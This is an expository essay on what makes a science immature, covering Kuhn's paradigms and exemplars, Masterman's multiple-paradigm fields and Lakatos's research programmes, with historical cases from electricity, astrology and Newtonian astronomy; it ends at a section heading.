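# What Makes a Science Immature: Criteria from the Philosophy of Science and Their Application to Disputed Fields

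## What it means to call a science immature

In the philosophy of science, an immature science is a field that investigates testable questions but lacks some feature that lets established sciences progress steadily. Philosophers disagree about what that feature is. They usually cite physics as a mature science and psychology as an immature one. *What Is an Immature Science?* (Hibbert, 2016) also lists neuroscience, sociology and anthropology among the fields most often called immature.

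People who call a science immature rarely complain that it does too little research. The psychologists Kevin Rand and Stephen Ilardi, whom Hibbert quotes, wrote in 2005 that psychology produces a massive empirical literature every year. They worried that its many research programmes mostly fail to connect with one another or with work in neighbouring sciences, so that findings accumulate without forming a coherent body of knowledge.

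The label also does not mean that the work is careless. In the early 1600s the alchemist Jan Baptist van Helmont planted a 5-pound willow in 200 pounds of soil and watered it for five years. The tree then weighed about 169 pounds, while the dried soil had lost two ounces. Van Helmont concluded that water had turned into wood. *What Makes a Mature Science*, an essay by the pseudonymous science bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold, uses the story to show what chemistry was like before it matured. His question was good, and his weighing showed that the wood had not come from the soil. But he had no settled results about air to suggest that a plant might draw its weight from there.

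Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. A *paradigm* is the set of concepts, methods, standards and model solutions that a research community shares. An *exemplar* is one of those model solutions, a solved problem that researchers learn from and copy when they work on new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* gives Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry as one of Kuhn's examples. (Kuhn used "paradigm" for both, which caused much confusion.) *Normal science* is research that solves puzzles within an accepted paradigm without reopening its foundations. A field is *pre-paradigmatic* while competing schools have not yet settled on a paradigm that supports such research. Kuhn's word *protoscience* covers fields that yield testable conclusions but do not show the clear progress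 of an established science. Chemistry was a protoscience before the mid-eighteenth century, as were, in Kuhn's view, many of the social sciences in the 1960s. In a reply to critics in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, Kuhn wrote that these fields "lack some element" that mature sciences have, and the dispute is over what that element is.

### Four conditions that are not immaturity

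The word "immature" suggests that a science is young and will mature with time. Hibbert objects that people have studied mind and behaviour since at least the ancient Greeks, so a lack of time alone cannot be psychology's problem. One could reply that psychology as a separate discipline is much younger than that, and the psychologist Arthur Staats described it as a science "early in its career". But Staats also thought that sciences overcome disunity only through long, hard work, which implies that any improvement comes from the work rather than the passing of time. A field might mature quickly after an early success or go for centuries without one.

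Pseudoscience is a more damaging comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) defines a pseudoscientific claim as one that is not scientific and that belongs to a doctrine whose main proponents try to present the doctrine as the most reliable knowledge on its subject. The entry illustrates the second condition with a biochemist. She is doing bad science if she misreads the result of one faulty experiment on a muscle protein, but pseudoscience if she runs one sloppy experiment after another and reads them all as support for the same claim, which other scientists do not accept. The difference is a deviant doctrine and a sustained effort to promote it. An immature science usually has no single doctrine to protect, and its own members are often the first to complain about its condition.

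The boundary is less clear for a field that tries to progress and fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Imre Lakatos would class a discipline that does not progress as pseudoscientific even if its members work hard to improve it. Paul Thagard's 1978 criterion also required that practitioners make little attempt to solve the theory's problems, show no concern for comparing it with rivals, and pick selectively among the evidence. Thagard later replaced this criterion with a longer list, but it suits the present purpose better than Lakatos's, which would class both a struggling but honest field and a fraudulent one as pseudoscientific, leaving almost no fields to call "immature".

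People also confuse immaturity with softness. They call a science soft for many reasons, including a lack of numbers, a lack of controlled experiments and weak predictions. *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli and Glänzel, 2013) describes an old hypothesis that gives the word a more definite basis. It holds that researchers lose the ability to reach consensus on theory and method as they move from simple and general phenomena, such as the dynamics of particles, to complex and particular ones, such as human behaviour. If that is right, softness comes from the subject matter, and a soft science may already be as orderly as its subject allows. Immaturity is a condition of the field and can change while the subject stays the same. Electricity, for example, was no more complex in 1700 than in 1900, yet Kuhn counted its study before the mid-eighteenth century as a protoscience.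 It is harder to establish that a science is both soft and mature, partly because many people treat consensus as the mark of both hardness and maturity. A lack of consensus alone doesn't show whether a field has yet to reach agreement or has a subject that will never permit it.

Finally, a mature science can contain open controversy, even about its fundamentals. The physicist David Bohm rejected the usual understanding of quantum theory. In Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, Kuhn admitted that he shared Bohm's discontent, but thought nobody was likely to resolve the theory's paradoxes without relating them to a concrete technical puzzle in current physics. Physics had plenty of such puzzles, and physicists could work on them without first settling what the theory meant.

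A field can even be wrong about something basic and still work well. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) points out that structural geology was a successful science between roughly 1920 and 1960, although geologists were mistaken about many of the mechanisms that shape the earth's crust and their theories ruled out sideways movement of the continents. Alfred Wegener's theory that continents do move was a conspicuous failure for about thirty years, then became the orthodoxy of the 1960s and 1970s after major changes. So error alone does not make a field immature, and disagreement does so only when it keeps researchers from building on one another's results.

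### What a criterion has to do

According to Hibbert, an account of immaturity should capture the intuition that physics is doing something better than psychology. It should also do more than excuse psychology's failings, and ideally it should give psychologists guidance on how to proceed.

Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes several differences between the natural and social sciences. Natural scientists write for colleagues who share their standards, so they can finish one problem and move on to the next. They tend to pick problems they have good reason to think they can solve, while social scientists often defend their choice of problem by citing its social importance. Natural science students rely mainly on textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate work. Social science students also read original works and encounter rival solutions that they must judge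 for themselves.

Anyone can check these observations, but they do not show that the differences are advantages. Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who also contributed to Lakatos and Musgrave's collection, called mature science as Kuhn described it "ill-conceived and non-existent". He thought that science advances when people develop competing ideas and criticise them, and that this goes on all the time, including in physics. This is a form of *pluralism*, the view that a field should maintain several frameworks, which goes further than observing that it has several. Even if Feyerabend is wrong, anyone who counts it against psychology that it lacks what physics has must also show that physics does better because of it.

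The term "immature" is easy to use circularly. If it only means "slow to progress", then saying that psychology progresses slowly because it is immature explains nothing. Slime Mold Time Mold find the same fault in explanations within psychology, such as the claim that people give more weight to recent events "because of the recency bias".

Laudan found a more elaborate version in the debate over scientific realism, roughly the view that science succeeds because its theories are close to the truth. Some realists claim that each new theory in a mature science preserves its predecessor as a limiting case, meaning that the old laws still hold approximately under restricted conditions. These realists generally define a mature science as one whose successive theories are related in this way, so they can dismiss any counterexample as immature science. One of them, Krajewski, conceded that this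 definition makes the claim true by definition. He fell back on the claim that every branch of science matures at some time, which he thought history could test. Laudan replied that no historical finding could refute this claim, since a science that has not yet matured may always do so later.

To avoid this problem, a criterion must rely on evidence that someone could gather without first deciding whether the field is mature. If Laudan is right that many immature sciences were successful for a very long time, the criterion must also allow an immature science to have successes. He lists theories that explained and predicted well even though they posited things that do not exist, including the phlogiston theory of chemistry and the effluvial theory of static electricity.

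The most contested requirement is that a criterion of immaturity should offer advice. Some social scientists had read the theory of paradigms as a recipe (agree on the fundamentals first, then start solving puzzles), but Kuhn replied in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume that they were badly misconstruing the point. He said that no prescription would turn a protoscience into a science, and that maturity "comes most surely to those who know how to wait". Hibbert thinks that a notion of immaturity is no longer useful if it leaves psychologists no route to improvement. The two positions differ more in tone than in substance. A criterion might correctly identify what a field is missing and still give its members no means of getting it, which would be disappointing but would not make the criterion false. Kuhn does give some practical guidance in refusing to prescribe a method, since he implies that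 a field cannot produce a consensus by declaring one.

### Which unit gets the verdict

Calling a field immature assumes that we know what counts as the field. In research on working memory, roughly the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, Hibbert reports that Russell Poldrack and colleagues found three different definitions of the term within cognitive neuroscience alone, each picking out a distinct process. A laboratory that adopted one of these definitions, measured it with one task and built each experiment on the last would look mature by most standards, because its methods would be stable and its results would accumulate. The subfield would look much less mature, because other laboratories would be studying different processes under the same name. Psychology as a whole might be judged differently again, depending on the state of its other subfields.

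Biology has a similar problem on a larger scale, because its maturity is, as Slime Mold Time Mold put it, "unevenly distributed". Cancer researchers have begun to classify tumours by the mutations that caused them instead of the organ where they appeared, and this helps predict which treatments will work. Yet biologists still lack objective criteria for separating one species from another. The question of whether biology as a whole is mature may therefore have no single answer.

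Philosophers who write about pseudoscience have had the same difficulty. They have applied the word to theories, practices, research programmes and single inquiries, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether any of these levels is fundamental. *Paradigmaticness of Disciplines* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland 2016) presents a way to estimate from published texts how far a discipline has a paradigm, and notes that it works at a variety of scales. The method can therefore compare a discipline with its parts, but researchers still have to choose the scale.

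Whether a science counts as immature can depend on which group of researchers is judged. A small enough group of like-minded researchers will agree about nearly everything, so a defender can pick the best laboratory, while a critic who wants a bad verdict can pick the whole discipline. But the groups within a discipline affect one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Kuhn, even a single school finds it hard to progress in a pre-paradigmatic field because it spends so much effort arguing over fundamentals with the other schools. It therefore seems reasonable to judge a unit large enough to include the people whose disagreement would matter, and to say which unit that is.

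### The criteria and the fields

The proposed criteria fall into six families:

- Kuhn looked for shared model solutions: researchers accept the same exemplars and use them to solve new puzzles.
- Lakatos looked for predictive growth in a *research programme* (a series of theories with a fixed core, adjustable auxiliary assumptions and a plan for developing them), which should produce successful *novel predictions*, that is, predictions of things not already known or not used in building the theory.
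- Sociologists and others who study publication records measure agreement, using traces that it leaves in journals, citations and vocabulary.
- A criterion of reliable measurement asks, among other things, about *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure.
- Stephen Toulmin, Jerome Ravetz and Richard Whitley turned to working standards and to the institutions that uphold them.
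- Hibbert, drawing on the philosopher Dudley Shapere, asks how far a field has accumulated reasons of its own, tested by success, for deciding what to study and how.

This report applies these criteria to four disputed fields. In international relations, scholars disagree about whether their successive theories of how states behave amount to progress. Psychology has a long experimental tradition, but doubts recur about what its tests measure. Machine learning has advanced very quickly on *benchmarks*, fixed tasks and datasets with a score, but has no accepted theory of why its methods work. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend, and some of its own researchers describe it as pre-paradigmatic.

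## Kuhn's criterion: shared model solutions

Kuhn first argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a science matures when its researchers stop arguing over foundations and begin to model their work on the same solved problems. He kept the general picture in a 1969 postscript and in his replies to critics, but withdrew the claim that immature fields have no paradigms.

### Electricity before and after Franklin

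Kuhn's fullest example, in *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of his 1962 book, is research on electricity. In the first half of the eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. They did real experiments, most read one another's work, and all drew on the same general picture of nature as particles in motion. But they disagreed about which effects were basic.

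One group, following seventeenth-century practice, started from attraction and from the charge that rubbing produces. It treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction, which Gray had only recently discovered. A much smaller group took attraction and repulsion to be equally basic, but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. Other experimenters started from conduction. They thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, rather than as an "effluvium" that streams out of non-conductors, as their rivals did, and they had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Each school could explain the effects it started from, but had to patch its theory to account for the others.

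Kuhn argues that when researchers have no agreed theory, every fact that might bear on the subject looks equally relevant, so they collect whatever facts are easy to reach, including many from crafts such as medicine and metalworking. Francis Bacon's seventeenth-century "history" of heat listed heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which was long too complicated for any theory to explain. Collectors also left out details that mattered. Almost none of the early histories of electricity mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after flying towards it, because the bounce seemed mechanical rather than electrical.

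The Leyden jar, a glass vessel with a conductor on each side of the glass, stores electric charge. It came out of one school's bias toward treating electricity as a fluid. Several members of that school reasoned that if electricity is a fluid, it should be possible to bottle it, and at least two investigators independently arrived at the jar in the 1740s. Kuhn doubts that anyone exploring at random would have found it.

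Benjamin Franklin tried to explain the jar almost from the start of his electrical research. According to a later chapter of Kuhn (1962), his explanation depended on induction, in which a charged body electrifies another without touching it. Earlier electricians had attributed such effects to electrical "atmospheres" or to leaks in the apparatus. By the 1740s Newton's theory of gravity had made attraction at a distance respectable, so electricians could take induction seriously as an example of it. Franklin's explanation of the jar was the best argument for his theory, and it won over most of the field, although the theory still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. In Kuhn's account, a theory has to look better than its competitors to become a paradigm, but it does not have to explain everything.

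Electricians who accepted Franklin's theory had a basis for deciding which experiments were worth doing, and they began to study a few selected effects in great detail with specially built equipment. Coulomb, for example, built an apparatus to measure the force between point charges because he already accepted that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance. He found his law, whereas people who had weighed electrical forces on ordinary pan balances had found no simple regularity. In the half-century after 1740, electricians added few new kinds of phenomena to their lists, but their work gained precision and depth. The writings of Cavendish, Coulomb and Volta seemed to Kuhn further from those of Gray, or even Franklin, than Gray's and Franklin's were from those of the sixteenth century.

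A shared paradigm also changes how researchers publish. Franklin wrote his *Experiments on Electricity* as a book for anyone who was interested. Once a textbook covers the foundations, a researcher can start where it leaves off and write short articles for colleagues. Before the end of the eighteenth century, lay readers needed electrical research explained to them. Kuhn also links a field's first specialist journals, societies and university courses with its first shared paradigm. These have since acquired a prestige of their own, he says, so a field that has them today may only be copying older sciences. The profession ignored those who refused to adopt the paradigm. Franklin reported that Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, "lived to see himself the last of his Sect", apart from one pupil.

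Even so, electricians did not agree on everything. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that electricity consists of two fluids, not one, and they stayed divided over this for many years. They soon concluded that no experiment could decide between the two versions, and both camps kept using the rest of Franklin's theory. They needed to agree on how to attack the next problem, but they could do that without agreeing on what electricity is.

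The story is better evidence for the order of events than for their cause. Kuhn tells it knowing that Franklin won, and he concedes that hindsight helps in recognising a paradigm. The electricians also acquired a consensus and a much better theory at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of their later progress came from each. The example therefore gives only limited support to the idea that a field can progress by agreement alone.

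### What the members of a mature field share

By 1969 Kuhn thought he had used the word "paradigm" too loosely. Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, had counted more than twenty uses of it. His definition was also circular, since a paradigm was what a scientific community shares and a scientific community was a group of people who share a paradigm. In the postscript Kuhn proposed to identify the community first, typically perhaps a hundred people, by looking at who attends the same conferences, who exchanges drafts and who cites whom. Only then would one ask what its members share. He called this a "disciplinary matrix" and described four of its components.

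Symbolic generalisations are formulas that members use without question, such as f = ma or Ohm's law. Researchers can apply mathematics to these formulas, which often define terms as well as describe nature. Models range from convenient analogies (the molecules of a gas behave like tiny billiard balls) to firm beliefs about what exists. Values include accurate prediction, simplicity and consistency, and people who share them may still apply them differently. Einstein found an inconsistency in early quantum theory unacceptable, while Bohr expected ordinary research to resolve it.

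Kuhn cared most about the exemplars, the concrete solved problems that students meet in laboratories, in examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters, and later in some journal articles. He thought that, at least at the start, students learn a theory by working through these problems. Philosophers had usually regarded them as practice in applying a theory the student already knows.

According to Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, or f = ma, but the equation takes different forms in different problems. For a falling stone, the force is its weight, mg, so the law becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), where s is the distance fallen and t is time. For a pendulum of length l at an angle θ from the vertical, it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²). Nobody can work out from f = ma alone which forces and accelerations to put into a new problem. Students regularly report that they understood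 a chapter perfectly but could not do the exercises. They get unstuck by seeing that a problem is like one they have already solved.

Researchers work in the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and saw that a pendulum with its weight at a single point behaves likewise. Huygens then treated a pendulum whose weight is spread out as many of Galileo's pendulums tied together, and imagined cutting them loose in mid-swing. Each would rise to its own height, but their common centre of gravity would rise only as high as the point from which it had fallen. Daniel Bernoulli in turn treated water leaving a hole in a tank as if it were Huygens's pendulum. In a brief moment, the water's centre of gravity falls slightly. If each drop of water then rose as high as its speed allowed, the centre of gravity would have to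 rise by the same distance it had fallen, and from this he could calculate the speed of the jet. All three used the principle that "actual descent equals potential ascent", but those words would tell almost nothing to a reader who had never seen the problems.

Agreement on a formula is therefore weak evidence that a field is mature, because researchers who state the same law may still apply it differently to a new case. A better test would be whether students in different departments learn the same worked problems and whether their teachers accept the same answers.

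### Early schools have paradigms too

In 1962 Kuhn treated the arrival of a paradigm as the sign of maturity. In the postscript he wrote that all scientific communities have paradigms, including the rival schools of the early period, and that the transition to maturity changes the paradigm's "nature". A mature field's paradigm identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and guarantees that a clever enough researcher will succeed. A puzzle, in this sense, is a problem that researchers expect current theory and methods to solve, so if they fail they blame themselves and not the theory. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, implied a universal gravitational constant, but for a century after the *Principia* nobody devised an apparatus to measure it. Physicists then measured it repeatedly, and none doubted that there was a stable number to find.

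In Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, Kuhn gave up the phrase "pre-paradigm period". He admitted that his earlier usage had made a paradigm sound like a mysterious property that, like charisma, transforms anyone who acquires it. He said he had not otherwise changed his description of how fields mature, in which several schools compete, one produces a notable achievement, and most of the others disappear.

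Kuhn understated how much this correction changed. In the 1962 version, a field was immature if it had no paradigm. In the later version, a school with its own textbook, heroes and favourite experiments already has a paradigm, and its maturity depends on whether that paradigm supports puzzle-solving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three things that a successful exemplar does for a research tradition: it suggests new puzzles, suggests ways of approaching them, and sets the standard for judging proposed solutions. On Kuhn's revised account, a school with a famous result that everyone admires but nobody can extend would have a paradigm and still be immature.

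### Four conditions for maturity

If "mature" meant only "has the kind of paradigm that mature sciences have", the criterion would be empty. Kuhn gave it more content in his reply in Lakatos and Musgrave. He limited the question to fields that aim to explain some range of natural phenomena in detail, and said that such a field first becomes mature when it acquires theory and technique that meet four conditions:

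1. Work in the field yields concrete predictions for some range of phenomena.
2. For some interesting class of those phenomena, researchers consistently achieve whatever the field counts as predictive success.
3. The techniques of prediction have roots in a theory that justifies them, explains why their success is limited, and suggests how to improve their precision and scope.
4. Improving the techniques is hard work, and at times demands the highest talent and devotion.

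The demand for concrete predictions comes from Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if observation could in principle refute it. His favourite example of a pseudoscience was astrology. He thought astrologers kept their forecasts too vague to fail. Kuhn pointed out that in the centuries when astrology was respectable, astrologers made many forecasts that failed outright, and they admitted it. They blamed poor tables of planetary positions and the fact that few people knew the exact moment of their birth. Kuhn saw nothing unscientific in these excuses, since doctors and weather forecasters make similar ones.

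Astrology therefore meets the first condition. It fails the second, because astrologers could not say in advance which of their forecasts would come true, except for those about the tides and the average menstrual cycle. By contrast, astronomers who used Ptolemy's theory always predicted the positions of the planets within recognised limits of error.

When a prediction failed, an astronomer could recheck old observations, take new ones, or adjust the epicycles and other geometrical devices in the theory. Each of these tasks posed a definite problem with a recognisable answer. An astrologer faced too many possible causes of failure, most of them beyond his knowledge or control. His theory made the craft plausible and gave a rationale for its rules, but a failed forecast gave him no way to improve them. Astrology therefore fails the third condition, and it has no work of improvement to which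 the fourth could apply.

Historians rarely get a comparison as well matched as astronomy and astrology. Ptolemy, Tycho Brahe and Kepler practised both, so the talent or seriousness of the people can't explain the difference between the two fields. Kuhn concluded that astrologers, having no puzzles to work on, would have failed to create a science even if the stars did govern people's lives. This goes too far, because in that case some forecasts would presumably have worked consistently, and astrologers would have had successes to build on. Whether a field can meet the conditions depends partly on its subject, so it is again hard to tell an immature science from one whose subject will never allow much order.

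The conditions are also demanding, and Kuhn conceded that together they describe a good scientific theory. Someone could check the first two against a record of predictions, though people will disagree about which phenomena are "interesting". The conditions fit historical sciences awkwardly. Kuhn rejected a possible repair of Popper's criterion that would require a science's conclusions to follow logically from shared premises, partly because it would exclude taxonomy, historical geology and the theory of evolution. But his own conditions rest on prediction, and those fields satisfy them only if "prediction" includes claims about which fossils will turn up in which rocks.

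Kuhn did not intend the conditions as instructions. "I claim no therapy", he wrote of the protosciences. The social scientists who took his book for a recipe had told Feyerabend that they meant to restrict criticism, reduce the number of general theories to one, and make students and restless colleagues conform. By Kuhn's own account this would be the wrong policy for them, because he thought that constant criticism and fresh starts are the main forces in a protoscience "and need to be". They do not produce steady progress, but neither would anything else until there is a good enough theory. His advice to trust the framework and work on its puzzles applies only after that.

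### Fields with too many paradigms

Masterman, who worked in what she called the computer sciences, was Kuhn's main defender in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume. She found normal science so familiar from daily research that she called its existence "crashingly obvious". But she objected that Kuhn had failed to distinguish several conditions that he called pre-paradigm science, and she separated them.

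In *non-paradigm* science, people have only begun to think about some aspect of the world. All facts seem equally relevant, everyone starts from the beginning, and the result is hardly distinguishable from philosophy. *Dual-paradigm* science is the crisis shortly before a revolution, when two paradigms compete for control of a recently united field. *Multiple-paradigm* science has far too many paradigms. Masterman thought the psychological, social and information sciences of her day were in this state. Each technique defines its own subfield, where researchers solve puzzles and may become technically very advanced. But each subfield is plainly narrower and more trivial than the subject people set out to study, and the techniques imply conflicting definitions of that subject. Researchers continue to debate fundamentals and make local but not long-run progress. This ends when somebody invents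 a deeper, though cruder, paradigm that absorbs the others or causes them to collapse.

Hibbert's example of working memory, where one term covers three different processes, fits this description well. Kuhn's original scheme would miss such a case. Each laboratory has exemplars and puzzles, unlike electrical research in 1730, but the subfield as a whole lacks the shared exemplars that electricians had in 1780. Masterman accepted that multiple-paradigm science is full science by Kuhn's standards if one judges each subfield separately, so the verdict of immaturity applies only to the larger field.

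She admitted a weakness in her own account. Researchers may start imitating one another before anyone has shown that their shared technique suits the problem. She saw such premature normal science "setting in all round us", especially where people used computers to give an impression of efficiency. To the researchers involved, it would look much like genuine normal science. She could only hope that such work eventually collapses or fails to yield results, which is little help to someone judging a field now.

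### Whether Kuhn praised dogmatism

In July 1965 Kuhn presented his views at a colloquium in London, with Popper chairing. He had called an earlier paper "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", and he now said that "the abandonment of critical discourse" marks a field's transition to a science. John Watkins, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, replied that Kuhn's view made the scientific community a closed society of closed minds.

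Popper agreed that normal science exists, and thanked Kuhn for making him see it more clearly. But he thought the normal scientist "a person one ought to be sorry for", someone whose teachers had taught him a technique without encouraging him to ask why it works. He thought the spread of this attitude endangered science and even civilisation. He also said that psychology and sociology are full of fashions and uncontrolled dogmas compared with physics. Kuhn's diagnosis was nearly the opposite, that immature fields suffer from endless argument over fundamentals.

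Both could be right, because the schools in a field can criticise one another a great deal while almost never addressing anyone's results. Kuhn noted that astrologers belonged to rival schools and criticised one another bitterly, but they argued about whose theory was less plausible, and failed forecasts played very little part.

In the same volume, Stephen Toulmin distinguished reasonable acceptance of a theory from dogmatic acceptance. Physicists between 1700 and 1880 took Newton's dynamics as their starting point because this was reasonable, and they remained free to challenge it. Those who clung to the particle theory of light out of respect for Newton, when rival theories had equally good experimental support, were dogmatic. Kuhn's criterion requires only the first kind of acceptance, but the two can look alike to an outsider.

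Kuhn replied in Lakatos and Musgrave that researchers have to live with a framework and explore it before they can break it. Detailed work within a theory eventually isolates the places where it fails badly, which is where criticism is most useful. He also thought it better for scientists to differ in how much they tolerate a theory's failures. Most judgements that a theory has broken down prove to be wrong, and if everyone accepted them at once, nobody would be left to rescue the theory. But there would be no revolutions if nobody took the risk of looking for an alternative.

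Kuhn recommended some dogmatism, but only for fields that already have a theory worth defending. Popper also thought that scientists who give in to criticism too easily will never discover how strong their theories are. Kuhn said that on this subject there was "not a great deal to choose between us", and he seems to have been right. But they differed over whether scientists should look for weak points or wait until they run into them.

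The historical objections are more serious. Popper pointed out that several theories of matter had competed fruitfully since antiquity without any becoming dominant. Feyerabend argued that physics in the middle of the nineteenth century had three incompatible paradigms, based on mechanics, the theory of heat and electromagnetism, and that friction between them brought down classical physics. In his view, which he credited largely to Lakatos, stubborn loyalty to a theory and the invention of rivals always occur together. Watkins added that a new theory takes years to develop, so somebody must be thinking heretically during the supposedly normal period.

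In the postscript, Kuhn answered the example of matter by appealing to scientific communities. Until about 1920, he said, no single group of specialists was responsible for the theory of matter, and different groups used different versions as tools. Chemists in the early nineteenth century all worked with constant proportions and combining weights while disagreeing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist. Kuhn partly conceded Feyerabend's point by allowing that results from one speciality can cause a crisis in another, and he gave Maxwell's laws as an example.

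This is a fair answer about the chemists, and it agrees with what happened to Symmer's two fluids. But it is risky as a general defence, because if every lasting disagreement shows that there were really two communities, no history could count against Kuhn. He can avoid this only by identifying communities first and independently, as he proposed, and in 1969 he expected others to work out how. The objections leave him with a weaker claim than the one he made in 1962. A mature field needs enough common ground for its members to recognise a solved problem, but it can contain rival theories and people working on the next theory.

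### Theologians and safebreakers

Watkins and Feyerabend also argued that Kuhn's description fits activities that nobody would call science. Watkins imagined a theologian who finds two biblical passages that seem contradictory. The theologian accepts the doctrine that the Bible, properly understood, contains no contradictions, so he is sure that a solution exists and that any failure will be his own. He is solving a puzzle within a framework he never questions. Kuhn had made a similar comparison himself, writing that scientific education is narrower and more rigid than any other, "except perhaps in orthodox theology".

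Feyerabend's example was organised crime. A professional safebreaker does no foundational research. He knows the existing types of safe, adapts his tools to the one in front of him, and loses standing with his colleagues if he fails. Crime even has outstanding innovators, such as John Dillinger, who rehearsed bank robberies on his farm in life-size models of the banks. Feyerabend thought the comparison showed that Kuhn had never said what scientists are after, whereas a criminal knows that he is after money.

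Kuhn replies in one bracketed sentence in Lakatos and Musgrave. He had confined his conditions to fields that aim to explain natural phenomena, and if the rest of the description also fits theology and bank robbery, "no problems are thereby created". Feyerabend could fairly say that this concedes his point, since the restriction supplies the aim he had found missing. The restriction is also the only condition that excludes safebreaking, because a competent gang can predict which safes it will open, open them consistently, draw on mechanics to improve its methods, and find the improvements difficult.

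The theologian matters more than the safebreaker to the question of maturity, because bank robbery is not a candidate for being a science. The theologian has accepted texts, model solutions, strict training and colleagues who agree about what counts as a good answer. A field that claims to study nature could have all of these too, and it would count as mature if shared exemplars were the only criterion. Kuhn's four conditions would still exclude it if its work yielded no concrete predictions, or none that came true with any consistency.

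## Lakatos's criterion: theories that lead to successful predictions

Watkins's example of the theologian shows that the members of a field can share model solutions without predicting anything. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, made prediction central to his criterion. In an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, he wrote that mature science consists of research programmes, while immature science consists of "a mere patched up pattern of trial and error".

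Lakatos's terms have spread well beyond philosophy. Thirty-three papers published in the first 25 days of 2015 cited him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* counts at most ten of them as purely philosophical. The others covered subjects such as international relations, clinical psychology and the sociology of the family.

### The parts of a research programme

Lakatos argued that a failed prediction cannot by itself refute a theory. A theory predicts an observation only with the help of other assumptions, such as how a telescope works or which bodies are close enough to matter, so researchers can always blame one of those assumptions and keep the theory. He therefore judged a series of theories instead of a single one, and asked whether supporters learn anything new when they revise their theory.

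A research programme has a *hard core* of assumptions that its members have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the core, and researchers adjust or replace these hypotheses when a prediction fails. Lakatos used the term *negative heuristic* for the rule against blaming the core for such failures (a heuristic is a guide to discovery). The *positive heuristic* is a partly worked-out plan for developing the belt, with hints about which simplifications to remove next and what difficulties to expect.

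Protecting the core can be reasonable even when the evidence looks bad. Many observations contradicted Newton's theory at first, and Newtonians turned one after another into support for it, mainly by overturning the assumptions behind them. In 1694 Newton told John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, to reinterpret some of his data because they contradicted Newton's theory of the moon. He also taught Flamsteed a better theory of how the atmosphere bends light, and Flamsteed corrected his figures. But if a programme stops predicting new facts, its members may have to abandon the core.

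### Progress and degeneration

Lakatos evaluated series of theories in which each theory modifies the last to deal with some anomaly and keeps whatever nobody has refuted. He called such a series *theoretically progressive* if each new theory also predicts some new and unexpected fact, and *empirically progressive* if observation confirms some of these predictions. A series that is both is progressive, and any other is *degenerating*. Within a programme, every new theory should predict something more, but the predictions only have to succeed occasionally.

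The new fact has to be improbable, or even impossible, given earlier knowledge. Someone who has seen one white swan and concludes that all swans are white will predict more white swans, but Lakatos did not count this as progress.

Lakatos illustrated both conditions with Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom, in which electrons give off light when they jump between permitted orbits. The theory developed very quickly for about a decade. When some spectral lines that it predicted failed to appear, Wolfgang Pauli proposed his exclusion principle, which explained their absence, reshaped the theory of the periodic table and predicted facts that nobody yet knew.

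Later repairs achieved much less. For molecules with two atoms, the theory predicted light at the frequencies

ν = (h/8π²I)[(m + 1)² − m²],

where h is Planck's constant, I is the molecule's moment of inertia and m is a whole number. The bracket equals 2m + 1, so the lines should lie at 1, 3, 5 and so on times a basic frequency. They did not, and Bohr's followers replaced m² with m(m + 1). The bracket then equals 2(m + 1), which puts the lines at 2, 4, 6 and so on. This fitted the data, but nothing in the theory had suggested it and it led to no new discovery. A rival programme, wave mechanics, soon explained such repairs from its own principles, and replaced Bohr's.

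### Newton's models and a series of patches

Newton's programme is Lakatos's main example of a positive heuristic. Newton began with one planet moving round a fixed sun, treating both as points. From this model he derived the inverse-square law for Kepler's ellipse. But his own third law of motion requires the planet to pull on the sun as well, so he let both revolve round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, at first ignoring their attraction to one another.

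Next Newton replaced the points with balls, because a point with mass would be infinitely dense. The mathematics was hard, and Lakatos says that it delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. Newton then worked on spinning balls and their wobbles, and after that on the forces between planets. He began to look anxiously at the facts only at this stage. The model explained many of them but failed on many others, and he went on to bulging planets. No observation had prompted the earlier changes. Newton knew that his first models were false and roughly how he would have to replace them.

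The second step can be put in numbers. If the sun stays fixed, then for every planet

a³/T² = GM/4π²,

where a is the planet's average distance from the sun, T is the time it takes to go round, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The ratio is the same for all planets, as Kepler had found. If the sun moves too, M becomes M + m, where m is the planet's mass. Jupiter has about 1/1047 of the sun's mass, so its ratio should be about a tenth of one per cent higher than that of a very small planet.

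An astronomer who knew only Kepler's rule, but had instruments good enough to detect the excess, could multiply Jupiter's ratio by 1.00096, give Saturn its own correction, and fit these data as well as a Newtonian does. But he would have to get each correction by measuring the planet it applies to, and he could not use it to learn about any other body. A Newtonian can predict the excess without measuring it, by working out Jupiter's mass from the orbits of its moons, which the first astronomer would have no reason to look at. The same mass also determines how strongly Jupiter pulls on Saturn.

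### Why the plan marks a mature science

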